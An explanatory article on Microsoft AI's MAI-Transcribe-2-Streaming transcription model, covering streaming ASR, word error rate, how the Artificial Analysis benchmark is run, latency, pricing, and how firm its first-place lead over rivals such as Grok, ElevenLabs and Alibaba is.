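# MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming: its first place on Artificial Analysis and how it compares with ElevenLabs

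## How real-time transcription works and how it is measured

MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming is a speech-to-text model that Microsoft AI released on 1 October 2026. It does streaming (or real-time) transcription, which means it turns speech into text while the speaker is still talking. Microsoft AI is the part of Microsoft that builds the company's own AI models, and Mustafa Suleyman heads it. Its launch post, *Our first streaming transcription model debuts at no. 1 on Artificial Analysis* (2026), leads with the model's ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that runs AI models on its own tests and publishes comparisons of their accuracy, speed and price.

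ElevenLabs, one of the rivals in that ranking, became known for synthetic voices, as Air Street Press' *Angelos Perivolaropoulos of ElevenLabs at RAAIS 2026* (2026) recounts. It now also sells transcription models for recordings (Scribe v2) and live speech (Scribe v2 Realtime).

Microsoft released three models that day, and only one of them transcribes speech. *微软上新三款语音AI模型*, 李's launch report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, lists the other two as MAI-Voice-2.1 and MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash. These are text-to-speech models, which generate spoken audio from written text. A voice agent, such as a program that answers a customer-service line, typically needs both transcription and text-to-speech. Transcription turns the caller's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and text-to-speech reads it aloud. The two jobs have separate speeds and prices, so a figure for one doesn't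 apply to the other.

### From partial to final transcript

A batch transcription model gets a finished recording, so it can use the end of a sentence to work out the beginning. Streaming is harder because the model gets the audio in short chunks and has to produce text before the sentence ends. *Selective Lookahead for Attention-Based Streaming ASR* (Jia, Tamm and Van hamme, 2026) gives two examples of the problems this causes for automatic speech recognition (ASR). If a chunk ends partway through "Irish", the best match so far may be "Iris". "Write" sounds exactly like "right", so only later words can show which one the speaker meant.

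Most streaming systems deal with this by putting out text that they may still change. A partial transcript is provisional. A final transcript is text that the model has committed to and will not revise. Amazon Web Services' *Streaming and partial results*, the documentation for Amazon's own transcription service, follows one sentence through the process:

| Seconds of audio received | Transcript | Status |
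|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | The Amazon. | partial |
| 2.5 | The Amazon is the law. | partial |
| 3.0 | The Amazon is the largest | partial |
| 3.5 | The Amazon is the largest ray | partial |
| 4.0 | The Amazon is the largest rain for | partial |
| 4.5 | The Amazon is the largest rainforest. | partial |
| 5.5 | The Amazon is the largest rainforest on the planet. | partial |
| 6.0 | The Amazon is the largest rainforest on the planet. | final |

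At 2.5 seconds the model had only the first sound of "largest" and transcribed it as "law", followed by a full stop. Half a second later it had enough audio to correct the word. It similarly changed "ray" to "rain for" and then to "rainforest". Only the status changes between the last two rows, and other software can use that change to determine when it is safe to act on the text.

Amazon also offers a setting that freezes all but the last few words of a partial. The text settles sooner but is somewhat less accurate. In Amazon's example, the frozen version of the sentence ends up with "rain forest" as two words because the model could no longer join them. Other systems instead revise the text at the end. According to *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026), the streaming version of Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR refreshes the displayed text once the utterance is over, using all the context it has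 by then.

### Word error rate

The standard measure of accuracy is the word error rate, or WER. A scoring program lines up the model's transcript with a correct one (the reference) using as few edits as possible, and counts the edits:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substitutions (wrong words), D is the number of deletions (missing words), I is the number of insertions (extra words), and N is the number of words in the reference. A lower word error rate is better.

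Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* gives an example in which the reference is "the cat sat on the mat" and the model's output is "cat is on the big mat". The output leaves out the first "the" (a deletion), replaces "sat" with "is" (a substitution) and adds "big" (an insertion). Three errors divided by six reference words gives a word error rate (WER) of 50%. Good commercial models do far better on ordinary speech. A WER of 2.5% means about one error in every 40 words.

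*Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) points out that the rate can also go above 100%, because extra words count as errors but don't increase N. If somebody says "yes" and the transcript reads "yes it is", the WER is 200%.

WER gives every wrong word the same weight. Suppose a caller says "okay so the account is 99527", which has six words (N = 6) if the number counts as one. A transcript with "and" in place of "so" has one substitution and a WER of 16.7%. A transcript with 99521 in place of 99527 has the same WER, but its error is much more serious because it could open a stranger's account.

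Scoring rules reduce this problem a little. Artificial Analysis deletes "uh" and "um" from both texts before comparing them, so those fillers don't affect the score. It also treats "twenty five" and "25" as the same and accepts spacing differences that don't change the meaning, which would probably excuse "rain forest" too. But getting "so" wrong still counts as much as getting an account number wrong.

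It is hard to decide how much more weight an error rate should give to important words. *KeyASRBench* (2026), a benchmark that checks whether transcripts preserve selected key phrases, notes that it is unclear whether an error in a name should count 2, 5 or 10 times as much as one in a filler word, and that the answer may differ between subtitles, meetings and finance. Some researchers report a second number instead. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) gives each system's ordinary WER alongside an error rate for sums of money only, because mistakes in those words cost money in a negotiation. A buyer can't tell from a ranking by WER alone which model is safest with account numbers.

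WER also depends on the audio used to measure it. The usual test set for comparing transcription across languages is FLEURS, a public collection of read sentences in many languages. Companies report FLEURS scores as an average over languages, so the result depends on which languages they include. Microsoft AI's *MAI Transcribe 2* reports a score of 3.4% over 25 languages for the batch model MAI-Transcribe-2. Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2.5* (2026) reports 4.5% over 64 languages for that model's successor, and calls it the company's most accurate transcription model to date. The two averages cover different sets of languages, so the higher number doesn't show that the newer model is worse. Microsoft AI gives no FLEURS score for MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming.

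### What waiting buys

A streaming model can make fewer errors if it waits for a little more audio, called lookahead, before it outputs text. Jia and colleagues measured this effect on a small research model, which they trained on about 360 hours of audiobook recordings and tested on 2,620 utterances. They cut the audio into chunks of 768 milliseconds and varied how many further chunks the model received before it had to commit to its text. They measured delay from the end of each word to the moment the system committed to it.

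| Extra audio before committing | WER | Median delay | 90th-percentile delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 238 ms | 696 ms |
| One chunk | 6.7% | 860 ms | 1,298 ms |
| Four chunks | 6.5% | 2,910 ms | 3,518 ms |
| Up to four chunks, only where waiting should help | 6.5% | 306 ms | 2,800 ms |
| The whole recording (batch) | 4.5% | – | – |

Waiting for one chunk of later audio cut the error rate by 1.8 percentage points. Waiting for three more cut it by only another 0.2 points and added about two seconds of delay for a typical word. The selective version does so well because most words gain nothing from the wait. It used later audio for about a third of the words and matched the best streaming accuracy at roughly a tenth of the median delay. However, the delay could be long for the words that used later audio, as the last column shows.

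The best streaming setting was still two points behind batch. In some of the remaining errors, the model assigns full confidence to the wrong word, such as one that sounds like the correct word. A system that waits only when confidence is low will not wait in these cases.

The point at which extra lookahead starts to reduce errors by less depends on the system. *VibeVoice-ASR-Streaming Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose error rate fell by 1.27 points with the first step of lookahead and 1.24 points with the second. Each step added 0.267 seconds of expected delay.

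Commercial models show the same gap between batch and streaming, on a smaller scale. Microsoft AI lists its batch MAI-Transcribe-2 at 2% WER on Artificial Analysis's test and its streaming model at 2.5%. Air Street Press gives ElevenLabs's batch Scribe v2 a WER of 2.3%. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced its streaming benchmark on 1 June, it put Scribe v2 Realtime at 3.64%. Artificial Analysis tests both kinds of model on the same audio, about eight hours of it, so the figures are roughly comparable. But the batch and streaming versions are different models, so missing context may not account for the whole gap.

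### The two delays

Artificial Analysis reports two delays for each streaming model, both measured from the end of speech, which a separate program detects. The time to first partial runs until the next partial transcript arrives. The time to final transcript, or final delay, runs until the final text arrives. Both include network transmission time.

A streaming model has usually been producing partials for several seconds before the clock starts, so "time to first partial" here doesn't measure how long a speaker waits to see the first word. Other companies do count from the beginning, so two vendors that both advertise a delay of 150 milliseconds may be timing different things. AssemblyAI, which sells a competing speech-to-text (STT) model, warns in *Evaluating Streaming STT models for Voice Agents* against relying on times counted from the beginning, because some providers send text before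 anyone has spoken in order to look fast.

For a voice agent, the delay before the final transcript matters most, because the caller is waiting in silence and time spent on transcription leaves less time for working out a reply. Soniox, another transcription vendor, describes the usual design in *partial vs final results*. The agent uses partials to show that it is listening and waits for the final before deciding what the caller said. An agent can also start work on a partial and discard that work if the text changes, but Soniox recommends this only where starting over takes little work and milliseconds matter. Artificial Analysis also suggests using the first partial in simple cases, such as a yes-or-no answer.

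Captions are different because viewers read the partials as they appear. They need each word soon after it is spoken, and they need the text to stay fairly stable, but what happens after the speaker stops hardly matters to them. For such uses, AssemblyAI recommends a third measure, emission latency, which is the time between a word being spoken and the model returning it. Amazon Web Services advises showing words that may still change, perhaps in italics, because small corrections bother viewers less than text that arrives in bursts.

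In dictation, the final text stays in the document, and the partials are a preview of it. Corti's *Interim Results*, documentation for a dictation product, also uses the word "preview". A doctor dictating a note can probably tolerate waiting another half second until the text is final, but a wrong drug name is a bigger problem because somebody has to catch it.

For many models, final transcripts are only slightly more accurate than first partials. In June, Artificial Analysis found an average difference of about 0.7 percentage points. One exception was Voxtral Mini Transcribe Realtime, whose WER fell from 9.6% at the first partial to 5.3% at the final, so an agent that acted on its partials would have worked from much less accurate text.

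### Comparing models on two measures at once

If one model is more accurate and another is faster, neither is better overall, so Artificial Analysis plots error rate against delay. It then draws a line, called the Pareto frontier, through the models that no other model beats on one measure without doing worse on the other.

Four models were on the frontier for first partials in June. From fastest and least accurate to slowest and most accurate, they were Deepgram Flux (0.019 seconds, 7.36% WER), Deepgram Nova-3 Realtime (0.057 seconds, 6.69%), Cartesia Ink-2 (0.072 seconds, 4.33%) and Scribe v2 Realtime (0.132 seconds, 3.65%). AssemblyAI's U3 Realtime Pro (0.47 seconds, 4.46%) was not on the frontier because Ink-2 was faster and more accurate.

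Being on the frontier is less impressive than it sounds, because the frontier always includes the most accurate model, however slow, and the fastest, however inaccurate.

### Two units of price

Microsoft quotes transcription prices in dollars per hour of audio. Artificial Analysis uses dollars per 1,000 minutes and converts other billing schemes, such as charges per token or monthly subscriptions, into that unit. Microsoft AI's limited-time price for MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming is $0.54 per hour. A thousand minutes is 16.67 hours, so this comes to $9 per 1,000 minutes, which can be compared directly with the $6.50 that Artificial Analysis gave for Scribe v2 Realtime in June.

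Text-to-speech is priced in a different unit from transcription because its input is text rather than audio. MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash costs $15 per million characters, according to 李, and there is no fixed rate for converting that to a price per hour of transcription.

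## What Microsoft released and claimed on 1 October 2026

MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming is the live version of MAI-Transcribe-2, a batch model that Microsoft AI released four weeks earlier. The streaming model transcribes 60 languages and detects the language continuously, so developers don't have to set one in advance and speakers should be able to switch partway through. The first partial transcript appears a little over 100 milliseconds after the model receives audio, according to Le Fil IA's *Microsoft AI lance MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming, modèle de transcription vocale en temps réel* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report by the news site MarkTechPost. 新浪网's *微软推出流式转录模型 MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming* (2026), a launch report on the Chinese portal Sina, gives a figure of under 100 milliseconds. The Sina figure is probably a slip, since Microsoft AI lists a latency of about 128 milliseconds.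 Microsoft AI labels this "model inference", which suggests that it excludes the time needed to send audio and text over the network.

The streaming model's accuracy probably varies a lot across the 60 languages. The batch model's average error rate on FLEURS is 3.4% over its top 25 languages, and *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (Microsoft AI, 2026) gives 5.2% over all 60. If both are simple averages from the same version of the model, the other 35 languages average about 6.5%, nearly twice the error rate of the top 25. The streaming model has less context, so it is unlikely to do better.

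Microsoft also reported an internal finding that in live dictation and captioning, words appear about twice as fast as with the closest competitor. Neither 李 nor Le Fil IA names the competitor. "Closest" could mean the next-fastest model or the next most accurate one, and in the second case a less accurate model could be just as fast as Microsoft's. The finding seems to be about the delay between a speaker saying a word and the word appearing on screen. Artificial Analysis starts both of its timers when the speaker stops, so its results can't verify the claim, and Microsoft is the only source for it for now.

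### Access and price

Developers can connect to the model through its Realtime API or the Azure Speech SDK. The Realtime API uses a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so an app can send audio and receive text at the same time. Le Fil IA describes this API as compatible with OpenAI's WebSocket interface, so a company already using OpenAI's live transcription should be able to switch without rewriting much code. The Azure Speech SDK is a software library that handles the connection, audio flow and retries after a failure for developers.

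Microsoft offers the model through Microsoft Foundry, its cloud platform for AI applications, and Azure Voice Live, its service for spoken conversations with AI. The model is also available through the web-hosting company Vercel, and people can try it in a browser in the MAI Playground. Microsoft has announced support for LiveKit, a toolkit for live audio and video, but it wasn't available at launch. Microsoft hasn't released the model's weights, so customers can't run it on their own machines.

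*微软宣布推出MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming* (新浪网, 2026) reports that the price of $0.54 per hour of audio is an introductory offer that runs until the end of 2026. The launch reports give no price for 2027, which makes it harder to choose a supplier now.

Microsoft's batch model costs $0.10 per hour, also until the end of the year, so live transcription costs 5.4 times as much. A call centre with 10,000 hours of calls a month would pay $5,400 for live transcripts or $1,000 for transcripts made afterwards. The extra $4,400 only makes sense if a person or program uses the text during the call.

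### What the streaming version leaves out

Le Fil IA noted at launch that Microsoft hadn't said whether diarization, which marks who said which words, works in streaming. Microsoft AI now lists diarization, word-level timestamps and keyword biasing as available in the batch model but not the streaming one.

Without diarization, a live meeting transcript doesn't show who said what. Many of the uses Microsoft AI suggests for the batch model depend on speaker labels, including meeting records and sales calls where a manager wants to know what the customer said. A phone system that keeps the two sides of a call on separate channels could transcribe each one separately, though this would presumably double the bill. Voice agents mostly don't need diarization because there is one caller and the agent's software already has the text of its own lines. They could still have problems if the call picks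 up a second person in the room or a television.

Word-level timestamps record when the speaker said each word. Video editors need them to line up subtitles with the picture, and a bank might use them to mute a card number in a recording. Live captions don't need them because each word goes on screen as it arrives. A developer could log those arrival times instead, but they include the model's delay, which varies from word to word.

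The streaming model's lack of keyword biasing is probably its most serious gap for voice agents. Keyword biasing lets a developer give the model a list of names or terms to recognize more reliably. A sample transcript in Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Transcribe-1.5* mentions colleagues called Aoife, Xochitl, Søren and Niamh. A company using the batch model could supply those names from its staff list. The streaming model has to work them out from the audio and the surrounding words, even a name like "Niamh", which is pronounced "Neev". Drug names on a pharmacy's phone line pose the same problem. An agent can reduce the risk by checking what it heard against the customer's record or by reading the name back, which takes time.

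For contact centres, Microsoft AI's *MAI Transcribe 2 Model Card* recommends diarization to separate the agent from the customer, and keyword biasing for product, policy and account terms. The streaming model supports neither. A company that needs both these features and live text could use the streaming model during the call and run the recording through the batch model afterwards. Using both models would cost $0.64 per hour of audio at current prices. The batch model transcribes an hour of audio in about ten seconds, so the labelled transcript would be ready almost as soon as the call ended.

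### The two text-to-speech models

MAI-Voice-2.1 is the more expressive of the two. It costs $22 per million characters and supports 23 languages in 26 regional varieties. 李 reports that it can keep the same voice across languages while using a natural local accent in each, so a company doesn't need a separate voice for every country. MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash, at $15, is for uses where speed and cost matter more. It generates 45 seconds of audio with an end-to-end delay of 150 milliseconds, according to Le Fil IA. Both models can clone a voice from a few seconds of reference audio, and Microsoft has added a consent mechanism to limit misuse.

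In a voice agent, the streaming model transcribes the caller's speech and one of the voice models speaks the replies. Suppose a caller says "I'd like to move my appointment on Thursday to the following Monday". Once the partial transcript includes "Thursday", the agent can start looking up the appointment. By the time the caller says "Monday", the agent may have found the booking and only need to check whether Monday is free. If a later partial transcript changes "Thursday" to "Tuesday", the agent only has to redo a quick lookup, as long as it hasn't moved the appointment yet.

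Artificial Analysis measured about 0.13 seconds from the end of speech to the final transcript, and the Flash model adds 0.15 seconds, for a total of about 0.28 seconds. An agent that has to reply within one second would have about 0.7 seconds left for the language model that runs between them. In practice it would have less, because it also has to decide whether the caller has finished or is only pausing. According to 李, Microsoft argues that using its models together saves time that can go to reasoning, calling other software and checking the answer.

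The speech parts of a ten-minute call would cost roughly 16 to 19 cents, not counting the language model. Transcription costs 9 cents if the model receives audio throughout. If the agent talks for five of those minutes at about 900 characters a minute, generating its speech adds about 7 cents with the Flash model or about 10 with MAI-Voice-2.1.

The transcription model supports 60 languages and MAI-Voice-2.1 supports 23, so in at least 37 languages an agent could transcribe the caller's speech but would need another company's voice, or an older Microsoft one, to answer.

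On 18 November, Microsoft (2026) announced that voice agents were generally available in Foundry Agent Service, its platform for running AI agents.

### From MAI-Transcribe-1 to MAI-Transcribe-2.5

Microsoft had been planning live transcription since the spring. Microsoft AI's *MAI Transcribe 1 Model Card* lists real-time transcription, diarization and keyword biasing as coming soon. Keyword biasing arrived first, in June, with the model described in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-1.5 Model Card* (2026). Diarization followed in September. Live transcription came last, in a model without diarization or keyword biasing.

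| Model | Release (2026) | Type | Languages | Artificial Analysis rank | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-1 | April | batch | 25 | 4th | 3.0% |
| MAI-Transcribe-1.5 | June | batch | 43 | 3rd | about 2.4% |
| MAI-Transcribe-2 | September | batch | 60 | 2nd | 2.0% |
| MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming | October | streaming | 60 | 1st (streaming ranking) | 2.5% |
| MAI-Transcribe-2.5 | December | batch | 65 | not given | not given |

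Microsoft's rise from fourth place to first spans two rankings, because the first place is for streaming models and the earlier places were for batch models. Its batch models never reached first place in the results listed here, but their error rate fell by a third in five months, from about one word in 33 to one in 50. PulseAugur's *Microsoft AI launches MAI-Transcribe-1.5 with 43 languages, faster speeds* reports an error rate of 2.4% for the June batch model, close to the streaming model's 2.5%. Microsoft's live transcription in October was therefore about as accurate as its batch transcription had been four months earlier.

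The September launch is also a reason to read Microsoft's superlatives carefully. Microsoft AI called MAI-Transcribe-2 the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model in the world, but the same announcement put it second for accuracy on Artificial Analysis. The claim to first place came from Microsoft's own FLEURS evaluation. eWeek's *Microsoft Takes on OpenAI and Google With 10-Cent AI Transcription* identifies the top-ranked model on Artificial Analysis as a preview of Alibaba's Fun-Realtime-ASR.

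Artificial Analysis ranked MAI-Transcribe-2 second for speed, at about 411 times real time, in an announcement reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 hits near-top accuracy at $1.67 per 1,000 minutes* (2026). The announcement described the price as one of the lowest among high-accuracy models, which is a weaker claim than "cheapest". These are very good results for a single model, but the headline overstated them.

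MAI-Transcribe-2.5 entered public preview on 3 December. Microsoft says that it is twice as fast as MAI-Transcribe-2, transcribes an hour of audio in under six seconds and accepts up to 10,000 keywords. It still costs $0.10 per hour. Microsoft also claims that it is more accurate on Artificial Analysis than Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe and ElevenLabs's Scribe v3, but the announcement doesn't include its error rate or accuracy rank there.

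Microsoft announced no streaming version of 2.5, so MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming is still its newest live model. The December post nevertheless recommends 2.5, a batch model, for voice agents. An agent can use a batch model if it waits for the caller to stop and then sends off the recording. That may be quick enough for some purposes, but there are no partial transcripts, so the agent can't look up an appointment while the caller is still talking. The speed figure doesn't help much in judging the delay, because a model can process an hour-long file efficiently and still have a fixed overhead on a three-second answer.

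The new model is more useful for the second pass after a call. Microsoft reports that it makes 66% fewer errors than MAI-Transcribe-2 when assigning words to speakers in complex meetings, at the same price. Someone who already combines live and batch transcription could replace the batch model and keep the live one.

### Suleyman's statement

According to second-hand accounts, Mustafa Suleyman said the new product was the most accurate real-time transcription model, and 55% faster and 60% cheaper than rivals such as ElevenLabs. The launch reports from 李, Le Fil IA and Sina don't quote him, so it is uncertain exactly what he said, when he said it, and whether all three claims were about one product.

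The accuracy claim fits MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming, which had just taken first place in the streaming ranking. It is harder to tell which model the two percentages describe, because Microsoft made claims about speed or price for several speech models within a month. In September, Microsoft AI said that its batch model, MAI-Transcribe-2, was seven times faster than ElevenLabs's Scribe v2 and had the best price on the market. The reported speed claim for MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming is "twice as fast", and it costs more than ElevenLabs's live model. 李 attributes both the 55% and the 60% to MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash, one of the text-to-speech models. A short post about all three October models could easily have put "most accurate" next to "55% faster", and someone paraphrasing it could have merged the two claims.

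## The Artificial Analysis test and the first-place result

The claim that MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming is the most accurate real-time model is based on one test, AA-WER Streaming. Artificial Analysis plays about eight hours of English speech to each streaming model, counts the errors in the transcripts and combines the results from three sets of recordings into one word error rate.

### The recordings

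| Data set | Content | Clips | Length of each clip | Total | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-AgentTalk | Speech typical of voice-agent use | 469 | 8–109 seconds | about 250 minutes | 50% |
| VoxPopuli | Speeches in the European Parliament | 628 | 5–38 seconds | about 119 minutes | 25% |
| Earnings22 | Companies' calls about their financial results | 6 | about 14–22 minutes | about 115 minutes | 25% |

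In one AA-AgentTalk clip, a caller who wants a payment plan gets the letters of an account number wrong, apologizes and corrects them. In another, someone asks to have the Philips Hue bulbs in the dining room set to warm amber. A model can't easily guess codes and brand names like these from the surrounding words.

Artificial Analysis keeps AA-AgentTalk private so that developers can't train their models on it. VoxPopuli and Earnings22 are public, so any company in the ranking may have trained on them, perhaps without noticing. A model will probably do better on recordings it was trained on. There is no sign that Microsoft's model gained from this, but it could affect the half of the score that comes from the two public datasets.

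In February 2026, Artificial Analysis corrected mistakes in the original transcripts of the two public sets. One VoxPopuli transcript had "third counties" where the speaker said "third countries", so a correct transcription counted as an error. Such mistakes matter more as models improve. If one reference word in 200 is wrong, a perfect transcript has a 0.5% error rate, which is a fifth of Microsoft's 2.5%. Artificial Analysis describes the corrected transcripts as its best effort and asks users to report remaining problems.

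In the same revision, Artificial Analysis dropped AMI SDM, a set of meetings recorded through a single distant microphone, because the transcripts weren't good enough. Earnings22 includes overlapping speech, but the test no longer has a set of recordings like those from a laptop on a conference table.

The scores that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in June for Microsoft's batch model MAI-Transcribe-1.5 show how the weighting works. The model had an error rate of 2.0% on AA-AgentTalk, 1.6% on VoxPopuli and 4.0% on Earnings22:

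0.50 × 2.0% + 0.25 × 1.6% + 0.25 × 4.0% = 2.4%

Earnings22 has half the weight of AA-AgentTalk, but each adds one percentage point to the total because the model makes twice as many errors on Earnings22. The six Earnings22 recordings therefore account for about 40% of the model's score.

### Sending the audio and timing the answer

Artificial Analysis streams the audio at normal speed, usually in 20-millisecond pieces. A ten-second sentence takes ten seconds to send, so no model can receive audio early. Silero VAD, a voice activity detection program, detects the end of speech. Artificial Analysis then signals the model to finalize its text and starts timing both delays.

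For models that don't accept such a signal, Artificial Analysis uses the first final transcript that arrives within two seconds of the end of speech. If none arrives in that time, it uses the first partial transcript that arrives afterward. If there isn't one, it uses the last partial that arrived before the two seconds were up.

Timing starts only once Silero VAD has detected the end of speech, so the published delays leave out the time an agent needs to decide that a caller has finished. If an agent waited for half a second of silence before deciding, it would get the final transcript from Microsoft's model about 0.63 seconds after the caller's last word, compared with the 0.13 seconds listed in the ranking. The omission affects every model, so it doesn't help or hurt Microsoft in particular.

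Artificial Analysis treats the long earnings calls differently in its two rankings. It sends batch models the whole call where it can. For most streaming models, it cuts the call into pieces of about 30 seconds and joins the transcripts before scoring them. The streaming result is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would transcribe an hour-long meeting, where it has to keep one session going and could use a name mentioned twenty minutes earlier.

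### Scoring the text

Artificial Analysis converts the transcript and the reference to a common form before it counts errors. It uses the normalizer from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, and adds its own rules. In one of its examples, the reference is "Hello, I'm Dr. Smith. I have twenty-five patients today." and the model's output, "hello i am doctor smith i have 25 patients today", counts as having no errors.

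The added rules mostly cover things that people write in several ways, such as phone numbers, clock times, web addresses and spelled-out names. "S I N G H" and "S-I-N-G-H" count as the same, and so do "7:00pm" and "7pm". Differences that change the meaning still count as errors, such as dropping the percent sign from "5%" or the zero at the start of an account number.

The test ignores capitals and most punctuation, so a model that never produced a comma could still come first. This makes sense for voice agents, because a language model can usually follow text without capitals or most punctuation, but it makes less sense for captions and dictation, where people read the text.

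Artificial Analysis calculates two error rates for each model. The first covers the final transcripts. The second covers the text the model had already finalized plus the first partial transcript that arrives after speech ends. In a clip of a minute or more, a model may have finalized most of the text before the speaker stops, in which case the two versions can differ only in the last few words.

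### The result

MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming came first on both error rates on 1 October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming claims the top speech-to-text accuracy spot* (2026) reproduces the Artificial Analysis announcement, which gives a final error rate of 2.5% at 0.13 seconds after the end of speech. 李 reports the same 2.5% for the first partial, at about 0.12 seconds. The previous leader, Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0 from SpaceX's AI division, had a final error rate of 2.7%.

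With this model, an agent has almost no reason to act on the first partial after the caller stops, because the final arrives about a hundredth of a second later. Le Fil IA argues that because the first partials are as accurate as the finals, an agent can start reasoning or calling tools before the caller has finished the sentence. But the partial that Artificial Analysis scores arrives after the caller has finished, so the test doesn't measure the accuracy of the mid-sentence partials an agent would need for a head start. Those may be good too, but they can't include words the caller hasn't said yet, and the model has had less context for the words they do include.

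The latency of about 128 milliseconds on Microsoft AI's model page may also come from the same measurement as the 0.13-second delay, since 0.128 rounds to 0.13. But Microsoft AI's label suggests that its figure excludes network time, which Artificial Analysis includes. Either Microsoft AI took the number from Artificial Analysis and mislabelled it, or two different measurements happen to agree. In the second case, the network added almost no delay in the test, and a customer far from Microsoft's servers should expect a longer wait.

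The test almost certainly included 38 models. 李 and Le Fil IA both put Microsoft's model first out of 38. 李 cites Artificial Analysis's own data, and Le Fil IA's article, though AI-written, summarizes a report by MarkTechPost. DoNews' *微软发布实时流式语音转写模型MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming* (2026), a short item on a Chinese technology site, puts the model first out of 28, which is probably a slip. The item carries a notice that its text is AI-generated and for reference only.

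The 38 models come from fewer than 38 companies. Deepgram, for example, already had two in June. Artificial Analysis chooses which models to include based on how significant they are in the industry and how well they perform, so a little-known model with a lower error rate could be missing.

### The size of the lead

Eight hours of speech at 150 words a minute is 72,000 words. At an error rate of 2.5%, Microsoft's model made about 1,800 errors, 7% fewer than the 1,940 or so that Grok's made at 2.7%. In a call in which the customer says 750 words, the difference is one or two words.

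Both error rates are rounded, so the real gap could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3 points, or about 70 to 220 errors.

A different eight hours of speech would have produced slightly different scores, and a gap this small might have shrunk or reversed. A confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the result, is the usual way to show this uncertainty. Artificial Analysis publishes 95% confidence intervals for its diarization ranking but not for word error rates.

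Both models transcribed the same words, so a rough estimate of the uncertainty needs only the words that one model got right and the other got wrong. Suppose the two models have 900 errors in common. Microsoft's model is then alone in getting about 900 words wrong, and Grok's is alone in getting about 1,040 wrong. If the models were equally good, each of these 1,940 words would be like a coin toss, and the two counts would typically differ by about 44, the square root of 1,940. The actual difference of 140 is more than three times as large, so it would very rarely happen by chance.

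But transcription errors aren't independent. A model that gets a company's name wrong will often get it wrong throughout the call, and a strong accent or a bad line affects many words in a row. If the errors come in clumps of four, the typical difference doubles to about 88, and two equally good models would differ by 140 or more about one time in ten. The number of shared errors and the size of the clumps are guesses, but Artificial Analysis could measure both from its transcripts. For now, Microsoft's lead over Grok is probably real but not certain.

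The six earnings calls are the main reason for caution about the first-place result. Each one makes up about 4% of the total score. If Microsoft's model had done five percentage points worse on one of them, its lead over Grok would have disappeared, and one executive with an unfamiliar accent or a poor phone line could make that much difference.

A model's overall rank also depends partly on how much each test set counts. In June, MAI-Transcribe-1.5 came fifth on AA-AgentTalk, second on VoxPopuli and fourth on Earnings22. Artificial Analysis (2026) found similar variation among batch models in February, when a different model came second on each set. The launch reports give only a combined score for MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming, so it could be first on all three sets or well ahead on one and behind on another.

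The lead over every model except Grok is much safer. The next models were at 3.1%, 0.6 points or about 430 errors behind, and clumps of four errors are far too small to explain that gap.

Accuracy scores seem to hold steadier than speeds when Artificial Analysis publishes new results for the same model. It measured MAI-Transcribe-1.5 at about 276 times real time in June. By September the speed was 190, according to eWeek, and a later version of Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists it at about 80. The error rate was 2.4% each time. Batch speed isn't streaming delay, but both depend on how busy a company's servers are, so the streaming model's 0.13-second delay may well change before its 2.5% error rate does.

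The biggest threat to the lead is a newer model. Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0 came out on 18 September, and Microsoft's model overtook it 13 days later. The lowest error rate for first partials fell from 3.6% in June to 2.5% in October. At that pace, a lead of 0.2 points equals about three weeks of progress.

### The Alibaba model with 1.7%

A more accurate streaming model seemed to exist in September. eWeek reported that MAI-Transcribe-2, with a 2.0% error rate, ranked second to Alibaba's streaming preview, Fun-Realtime-ASR. If Alibaba's model had an error rate below 2.0%, Microsoft's streaming model, at 2.5%, should not have ranked first a month later.

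The Alibaba model in that ranking wasn't a streaming model, despite its name. IT之家's *阿里升级Fun-ASR-Realtime语音识别模型，支持30种语言+16种方言* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, distinguishes Fun-ASR-Realtime, which transcribes live speech, from Fun-ASR-Flash, the offline version for finished recordings. Artificial Analysis lists Fun-ASR-Flash under its former name, "Fun-realtime-ASR-preview". The offline version came first, with an error rate of 1.7%. 钟 (2026), in *阿里语音识别模型重大升级，行业词识别率突破95%且长音频不丢词*, also attributes the 1.7% and the first place to the offline version.

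Artificial Analysis's listing fits this account. It gives the Alibaba model a speed factor of about 20, meaning it transcribes about twenty minutes of audio in one minute. That measure applies only to batch models, since a streaming model can't transcribe words before they are spoken. eWeek probably took the word "streaming" from "Realtime" in the model's name.

Alibaba's live model could still be a strong competitor. According to IT之家, Alibaba says the model's streaming accuracy is close to that of the offline version and its first words appear after a delay on the order of 100 milliseconds. To beat Microsoft on AA-WER Streaming, its error rate would have to be less than 0.8 points above the offline model's 1.7%. Other companies' results suggest that either outcome is possible. Microsoft's streaming model has an error rate 0.5 points higher than its batch model's. Google's gap is 1.4 points,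 at 4.0% against 2.6%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe lands #5 on AA-WER with 2.6% error rate* (2026).

Alibaba's published accuracy figures for its live model don't help much, because they are for Chinese dialects. The model recognized an average of 88.62% of characters correctly across 16 of them. The launch reports for Microsoft's model don't include an AA-WER Streaming score for Alibaba's model.

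### Whether it is the most accurate real-time model

Microsoft AI correctly states in the title of its launch post that the model debuted at number one on Artificial Analysis. Second-hand accounts attribute a broader claim to Suleyman, that it is "the most accurate real-time transcription model", which is true of one test in one language.

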